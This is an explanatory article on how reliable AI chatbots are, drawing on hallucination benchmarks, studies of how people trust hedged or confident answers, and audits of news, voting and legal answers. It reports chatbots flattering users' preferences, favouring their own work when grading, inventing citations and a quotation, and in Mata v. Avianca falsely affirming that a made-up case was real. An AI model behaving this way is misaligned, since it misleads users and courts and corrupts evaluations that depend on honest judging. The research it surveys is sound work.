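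Neither rule quite matches professional work, where one invented clause can spoil an otherwise good contract. On a set of 120 private legal tasks, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is harsh as a measure of average quality, but probably close to how a client would judge the work.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

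Leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, even though AI systems have helped to produce computer-checked mathematics on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 18 recent models fail at tasks that people find easy. One question asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in each family require the same skill but differ in names, layout or other details.

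Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The main score estimates how often a model would get all 16 replies right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. A single wrong reply can therefore lower the score a lot. If a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six, 23 of its 24 replies are right, or 96%. But a random choice of four of the six replies to the fourth question leaves out the wrong one only a third of the time, so the score for the family is 33%.

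| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Whole family right, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8% on whole families. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct replies in a row only 61% of the time, so the errors are evidently concentrated on particular questions.

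Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question again may not help much in catching its mistakes. It gets 2.2% of its replies wrong, and giving it four tries at each question corrects almost none of them. Its wrong answers may differ between tries, which would still be a warning. Agreement among repeated answers was the signal of confidence that held up best after post-training, but it probably reveals less about errors in a model this consistent. It should catch more mistakes in Flash-Lite, which is right about 69% of the time on one try and gives at least one right answer in four tries 84% of the time.

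Asking a second model is not an independent check, because different models can fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong replies out of 108. The other three versions together drew only 11 wrong replies. Kelly and colleagues had checked by hand that the difficult version was unambiguous and used the same logic as the others. A correct answer to one question is also weak evidence that a model will answer a similar one correctly, since most families with any failure had exactly one troublesome question.

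About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, mainly by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. The nine strongest models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions and 64% to 89% on those with pictures. Longer reasoning hardly improves scores on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Many of the wrong answers were close to right, often off by one, so they would be easy to overlook.

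Models still sometimes follow familiar text instead of the text they are given, as GPT-4 did when it wrote "changed" for "chanted". In about 8% of wrong replies, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though a key detail in the question was different, or accepted a false premise. Errors in carrying out simple procedures on text came almost entirely from the smallest models. In 42 of 132 such cases, the reply worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer, which someone who read the working would have noticed.

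A user's own sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to which answers to check. People tended to do worst on the types of question where models did best. They were least accurate at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and good at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. An assistant's expressions of doubt may not help much either. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label correct answers for doubt in the same way, so it's unclear whether the models expressed it more often when they were wrong.

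People also make mistakes on such questions. Individual volunteers, working without calculators or other tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family, which is lower than the single-try score of 12 of the 18 models on the full set. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the other versions or have them repeat their answers, so there is no human score for 16 correct answers in a row. The case for caution holds even if people do no better, because a business that sends 10,000 easy requests a day to a model that fails 2% of them still gets 200 wrong results a day.

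### Test questions and ordinary questions

These error rates don't apply directly to everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that models get wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) likewise filtered the questions in *AA-Omniscience* to be difficult for the strongest models of the time. Someone who asks an assistant for the capital of Peru should expect an error rate much lower than 12%.

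In other ways the tests are easier than real use. Kelly and colleagues started this stage with 251 families that people could solve, then audited them and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, unclear pictures, faulty reference answers and similar defects. Nobody audits the questions that people type into a chatbot. Those questions may leave out a date, rest on a mistaken assumption or include a blurred photograph, and they may have no single right answer.

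Contamination is another worry, because a model trained on a test's questions can score well from memory. The usual defence is to keep some questions private. If developers had trained on AA-Omniscience's public questions, models should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models in October 2026, models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions on average. This is good evidence that the scores don't come from memorised test questions, though it can't show how models would do in fields the test doesn't cover. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, so later models will face mostly unseen ones.

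Even a private question tests only one wording. Most benchmarks use one version of each question, and a benchmark that used any of the other three versions would have missed the one that 15 models failed. An average score can therefore be accurate without revealing an unusual wording that nearly every model gets wrong.

### Answers that can be checked

These averages hardly matter for tasks where a user can check the answer. In 2026, work with Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

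The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. From its derivatives one can compute a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space around each point. For this map it is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

The result is the same at every point. Another polynomial map can also undo this one, since subtracting the square of the second number from the first recovers $x$. According to the conjecture, some polynomial map reverses the original whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

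A single map with a constant, nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because such a map has no inverse. Anyone can check a proposed example by working out the derivatives, multiplying out the determinant and putting in the two points. The check takes a computer algebra program very little time. Trust in the answer rests on this calculation, which would give the same result if Fable had written the formula with 5% confidence or if a person had guessed it.

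Readers can check most answers only in part. Tests of a program cover only the cases someone thought of. Opening a cited judgment shows whether it exists and what the court decided, but not whether it is the best authority for the argument. Still, a partial check often takes much less work than finding the answer oneself, so HalluHard's requirement that models cite their sources is useful to readers who open those sources.

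Forecasts are much harder to check, because judging whether a 70% forecast was a good one takes a fairly long record, not a single outcome. Of 100 independent events with a true chance of 70%, about 70 should happen, but chance alone will often move the count by four or five in either direction, so it is hard to distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that is a few points off. Turtel and colleagues found that sound training rewards don't guarantee calibrated forecasts. A good score for recalling facts is also very weak evidence that a model's 70% forecasts are reliable.

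### How long published weaknesses last

Much of what people believe about the failings of chatbots comes from older models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the original tests on 20 language models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

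Findings about language models that no longer hold include miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text and inventing references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing a rate at or near zero for the best current models. Invented references were the standard example of a model producing likely words rather than true ones, so this drop shows that later training and better systems can greatly reduce a fault that seemed to follow from text prediction itself.

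People still encounter fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Many of these papers were probably written with the help of older or weaker models than the ones Queen and Zou praise, but their errors remain in the literature after those models are retired. Lawyers have also submitted court filings with fabricated citations.

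The findings that expired did so after about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's Russian report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while their stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. Hallucinations in specialised fields have weakened but not expired, which fits the results from HalluHard. The "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B can't infer that B is A, has also weakened but not expired.

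One of the three effects that grew stronger is that a model's praise follows the user's preference. But six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the tendency to abandon a right answer when the user objects. Current models therefore seem better at standing by a fact under pressure than at giving an honest opinion of something the user likes. Models' preference for their own work when they act as judges also grew, which could bias the many benchmarks that use language models to mark answers. Kelly and colleagues used a Gemini model to grade all the models. A Claude model that reviewed the failures judged that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might deserve credit, but Kelly and colleagues accept that some bias could remain.

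Published research can't easily keep up with new models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the typical one tested a model that was 15.6 months old when the work appeared online. In 2026, 69% of them covered models at least a year old. Turner cites a paper from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students outperform "generative AI" on certain exam questions, but which tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Even consecutive versions of the same model can differ a great deal. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 got whole families right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for Fable 5.2.

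## Experiments on how people judge model answers

People who use an accurate model can still end up with wrong answers, because they have to decide what to ask, what to accept and what to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on the chatbots that companies, clinics and other organisations offer to the public. It describes a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what might be wrong with a patient. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the same models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual resources.

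### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers can ask people how likely a model's answer is to be right, then compute the same calibration error and discrimination that they compute for the model's own confidence. They can also record which answers people accept, but then they have to count right and wrong answers separately, because the total accepted doesn't show whether people can tell them apart. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a person accepts 80 of its answers. The person may have accepted exactly the 80 right ones, or may have chosen at random and accepted about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

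A person who accepts a model's answer may not be relying on it, since they might have given that answer anyway. In an experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who never saw an AI system's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions still matched them 58% of the time. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) address this by having people answer first, see the model's advice, and then answer again. When the advice contradicts the first answer, appropriate reliance means switching if the advice is better and keeping the first answer if the advice is worse.

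### Confidence in an explained answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of people's confidence with a model's, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used 350 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects for each of two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 336 trivia questions for a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal probabilities, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations were the model's defaults for 122 participants, and varied in length and in how sure they sounded for another 179.

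| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Small GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points** | | | |
| The model's own | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People's, default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People's, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 is chance)** | | | |
| The model's own | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People's, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
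| People's, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When people read the models' default explanations, they told right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities did this much better. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations, perhaps because training on human preferences favours a confident tone. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors in it.

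On the multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overconfidence. The size of that error depends heavily on the questions, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low. The small GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer 80% confidence would be 17 points overconfident on the smaller set and 5 points underconfident on the larger one. So people may be much better calibrated about a current model simply because it is right more often, without being any better at picking out its mistakes.

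Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and the briefest replies, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", had about nine. Across the three models, discrimination, which measures how well people's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies.

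The gain from matched wording is partly simulated. The researchers assigned "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to questions regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the wording fitted that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted confidence of up to 65% and "sure" fitted confidence above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to get the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, matched wording still did better than the default explanations, with a calibration error of 20 points and discrimination of 0.65.

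Matched wording didn't improve people's own answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they overruled it on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can look it up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

The calibration errors in this experiment are those of models that have long been replaced. The effects of answer length and of phrases such as "I am not sure" depend on how people read, so they should persist with newer models.

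### Hedged answers

In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions. One group got no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, and half of these answers were wrong. The researchers based them on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two of these groups, they added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could use any other source.

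| Group | Gave the system's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. A further analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people relied less on the system's wrong answers.

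The researchers placed these hedges without regard to whether the answer was right, so the hedges carried no information about accuracy. They could help only by making people more wary in general, which is useful when a system is wrong half the time. Consistent with this, people in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74%). With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same wariness would mostly lead people to doubt correct answers. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which is a commercial drawback.

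Small differences in how an answer is worded can greatly change how many people rely on it. In a simulated trivia task reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A developer who chose "pretty confident" over "pretty sure" could therefore increase how much people rely on a model without changing its accuracy.

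### Style when accuracy stays the same

These experiments vary features that often come with fluency, such as length, a confident tone and friendliness, and show how well people can judge fluent text that is wrong. All the answers in them are fluent, so none of them includes the strictest test of whether fluency misleads people, which would be to show people the same claim in polished and in clumsy prose.

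Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about gardening, physics or medicine, in which the answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, that was five times the correct dose. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers with high confidence scored 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62, so an arbitrary sign changed people's ratings about as much as a real error did. Both effects were small, and people had only the screenshot to judge from.

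Once people learned whether an answer was right, its correctness affected their trust far more than anything else did. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong. People can evidently use information about accuracy, but they couldn't get much of it from the text.

Users also need to know what a confidence label means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about labels such as "85%", some thought the number was the chance that the answer was right, others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and others thought it showed how closely the answer followed a source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and said she would therefore not need to check it herself.

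A friendly tone may also make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. One group saw plain answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and "Amazing question!" at the start. After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreement to 67%. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems more likely to make people somewhat readier to agree with answers in general than with wrong answers alone. The evidence is rather weak, because the effect of warmth on people's accuracy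 was small enough to be due to chance.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help readers find errors by giving them more to examine. The experiment used 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. They chose two-option questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, and varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The first two columns of figures below show their results. The last two are calculated from these and show how often people would end up with the right answer if Theta were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

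| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | People right if Theta is right 50% of the time | People right if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The best format, however, depends on how accurate the model is. Sources alone work best when Theta is right half the time, but sources with explanations work better once Theta is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming people behave the same way at both levels of accuracy. A format that seems dangerous in an experiment with many planted errors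 may therefore be a sensible choice for a more accurate system.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They also spent about twice as long on the question. Because people chose whether to click, the difference in accuracy may partly reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

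Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share just under half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The difference suggests that people read explanations closely enough to catch some errors, but it could come partly from the particular questions, since only three of the twelve wrong answers had contradictory explanations.

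### Warnings and highlighted words

Bo and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a chatbot's answers in a trial with 400 people. The first put a disclaimer under every answer, which a developer can do at almost no cost. The second highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third gave an "implicit answer", reasoning that leads to an answer without stating it. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers.

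The methods reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. This trade-off gets worse as models improve. If a model is right 90% of the time and a warning makes people reject more of its answers at random, they lose nine right answers for every wrong one they avoid.

The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions but not on the jars. Implicit answers made people better at sticking to their own correct judgement, though the answers took significantly longer to read. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people like the advice less. Highlighting marks improbable tokens, and a token may be improbable because of the choice of wording rather than because the fact is doubtful. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than after they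 chose correctly.

Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a general warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had no effect on whether medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For example, a bank could warn customers that its chatbot often misstates overseas fees, so that they know to check them.

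The review also notes that most experiments measure only whether people relied on an answer. Someone may suspect an answer but not check it, or check it and miss the error, and a warning that fails to prompt checking needs a different remedy from one that prompts checking that misses the error. None of the studies in the review varied the subject matter to see whether people are more sceptical about some topics. Warren and colleagues did, and found that participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics answers. Participants gave lower ratings to both right and wrong medical answers, so the lower ratings reflected caution about medicine rather than skill at finding errors.

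A warning may not protect an organisation from liability for its chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Who checks, and how

Yazan and colleagues also recorded which web pages people opened while they answered the six questions. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 opened them for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open these pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people opened them. Many volunteers dropped out when asked to install the tracking software, so those who stayed may not be typical.

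Opening more ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. For instance, French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, so Suriname was the right answer at the time to a question about countries. People who consulted more AI sources besides the chatbot were more accurate. This may be due more to differences between people than to the extra sources, because the same person did no better on the questions where they used such sources most. Different models can also make the same mistake, as Kelly and colleagues found.

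How people work with a chatbot can indicate whether they are checking its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students. The tasks were to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let few errors into their work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let in many skipped the initial reading, pasted whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answers. Some of them had doubts and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. The time limits made it hard to finish without the chatbot. The patterns are also correlations, so making people read the task first wouldn't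 necessarily make them more careful.

### From one right answer to another task

People also use what a model got right or wrong to predict where else it will succeed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such predictions across 79 tasks. The predictions followed patterns consistent enough for a computer program to learn, but the models' actual strengths often didn't fit those patterns.

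The mismatch can make a more capable model worse in practice. In a made-up example, a weak model makes a silly mistake, so its user gives it only 20 simple tasks, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model answers a hard question well, so its user gives it 100 tasks that look easier, and it gets 90 right. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 10, the weak model scores 9 and the stronger one scores -10. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse on the tasks people chose for them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

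GPT-4 is now an old model, but people's habit of generalising from one task to another doesn't depend on the model. The habit works reasonably well with colleagues, since someone who can prove a theorem can nearly always count coffee mugs. The same isn't true of current models, so a model's success on a hard problem is a poor reason to skip checking its answer to an easy one.

### When a check is worth its cost

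Nobody can check everything, and a person with calibrated trust wouldn't try to. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 100, that a check costs 2, and that the check always reveals an error in time to avoid the loss. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, checking pays when

$$100\,(1-p) > 2$$

Suppose an unchecked error loses 100 units and checking an answer uses 2. The expected loss from not checking is 5 units at 95% reliability and 1 unit at 99%, so checking is worthwhile only when reliability is below 98%. A small difference in reliability can therefore change the right decision. The stakes can change it too, because if an error lost 1,000 units, checking would be worthwhile even at 99%.

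A real check catches only a fraction $d$ of errors, so it saves $100\,d\,(1-p)$. At 95% reliability, it must catch more than 40% of errors to save more than the 2 it takes. The people who opened Theta's sources corrected its wrong answers only 13 percentage points more often than those who didn't. A check that caught 13% of errors would save about 0.65, which is less than it takes.

A signal that separates doubtful answers from reliable ones can save more than a rule that treats all answers alike. Suppose 100 answers are 95% reliable on average and, as before, a check catches every error. Suppose also that the model's wording correctly marks 80 of the answers as 99% reliable and the other 20 as 79% reliable.

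| What the user checks | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The 20 doubtful answers | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 20 answers at random | 40 | 400 | 440 |

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read default explanations had a discrimination of about 0.6, so they would be closer to picking at random than to picking the 20 doubtful answers.

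## Evidence from everyday use

Whether checking answers is worth the effort depends on how often they are wrong in ordinary use and how much harm the wrong ones do. In laboratory experiments, researchers usually set both. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from fact checkers, broadcasters, courts, chat logs and surveys. Much of it comes from people who were looking for mistakes, so it is much better evidence that harm happens than of how often it happens.

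### The same questions every day

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report on the tests, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers simple facts and contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged by hand whether each answer was accurate, current and balanced, whether it cited good sources and made uncertainty clear, and whether each chatbot gave materially the same answer over time.

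Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but on only 22 subjects. The data are therefore well suited to finding answers that change, but give a poor estimate of how often a chatbot is right in general.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the false claim at the center of some of the more sensitive ones. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one gave no coherent answer. Other faults were less erratic. Chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking again the next day probably won't reveal that a rule is outdated, because a chatbot may repeat it until it finds a newer page.

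Wrong answers of this kind sound like right ones. In a test reported in BMJ Future Health (2026), five chatbots were asked 250 health questions. They refused only two and answered the rest with consistent confidence and few caveats. They did worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, but readers could not have told this from their tone.

### Claims that fact checkers have not yet covered

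In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims that were spreading online. They asked a neutral question just before publishing a fact check, then asked it again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One recorded error can cover several models, as when Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real.

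Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or video, as did most of the models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam. Models often did better once a fact check was published online. For example, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then got it right. But Grok, after dropping a quotation it had made up from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, wrongly answered that he was not the mayor.

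OpenAI objected that the reporters had used a developer channel instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The second point matters a good deal because describing an unseen picture is a different fault from misreading a visible one, although a model that couldn't open a picture should have reported that. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The fact checks were probably online by then, so the retest doesn't show what a user would have read on the first day.

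Full Fact doesn't say how many questions the reporters asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Even a rate would apply only to new false claims, and a search engine finds little accurate text about those.

### News and voting

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised one of the largest audits of AI answers to questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries marked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, the journalists used the free default versions, asked questions such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and removed the chatbots' names before marking.

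Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. Gemini's figure is high mainly because 72% of its answers had faulty or missing attribution. An answer with no source may still be true, but other answers were false, such as Perplexity's statement that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where no law regulates it. EBU and BBC researchers saw some progress since an earlier BBC study but concluded that assistants were still not a reliable way to get news.

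Two American audits from 2026 give more recent figures. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, researchers put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and language models calibrated against human experts marked the answers. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the results for election questions. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting before the November midterm elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which cites an NPR story. In all three audits, the size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

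| Audit | Broader measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news, 2025 | About 45% had a significant problem of any kind | 20% had a major accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, elections, 2026 | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
| Dewey Square Group, voting, October 2026 | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter |

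A voter who gets a wrong deadline may miss the chance to vote, so the 5.9% is probably the most useful number in the table. One of the seven products was Google's AI Overviews, which has 2.5 billion users a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. If one in 10,000 of those users got a misleading answer each month, that would be 250,000 people.

Error rates also varied widely between chatbots. Forum AI found a factual error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. On voting questions, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated one time in ten, Copilot one in four and Claude one in three. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A month later, a Claude model had the best recall of any model on AA-Omniscience, but registration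 deadlines should be looked up rather than recalled.

Chatbots can do much better than this on the day's news. In February 2026 researchers asked six of them about stories that the BBC had published hours earlier, and the best answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly. All six did worst in Hindi. In an example from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. A model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The researchers counted this as an error, though a reader might want to know that the two sources disagree.

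### Invented cases in court

Some of the best records of harm from false answers come from courts, where an opponent has a reason to look up every citation and a judge describes the result in writing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of chat logs, gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court dealt with in 2023. Roberto Mata's lawyers, who were suing the airline Avianca on his behalf, filed a brief citing earlier decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, so the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They sent in texts that ChatGPT had also written. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to the real judges named as authors of the invented opinions.

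Courts have since become less patient with this excuse. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse". He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but granted at least part of the lawyer's motion. A client can still have a good case when the lawyer cites an invented decision. In another ruling, Judge Linda Kevins of New York pointed out that invented citations waste other people's money, because the opposing party and the court have to search for decisions that don't exist.

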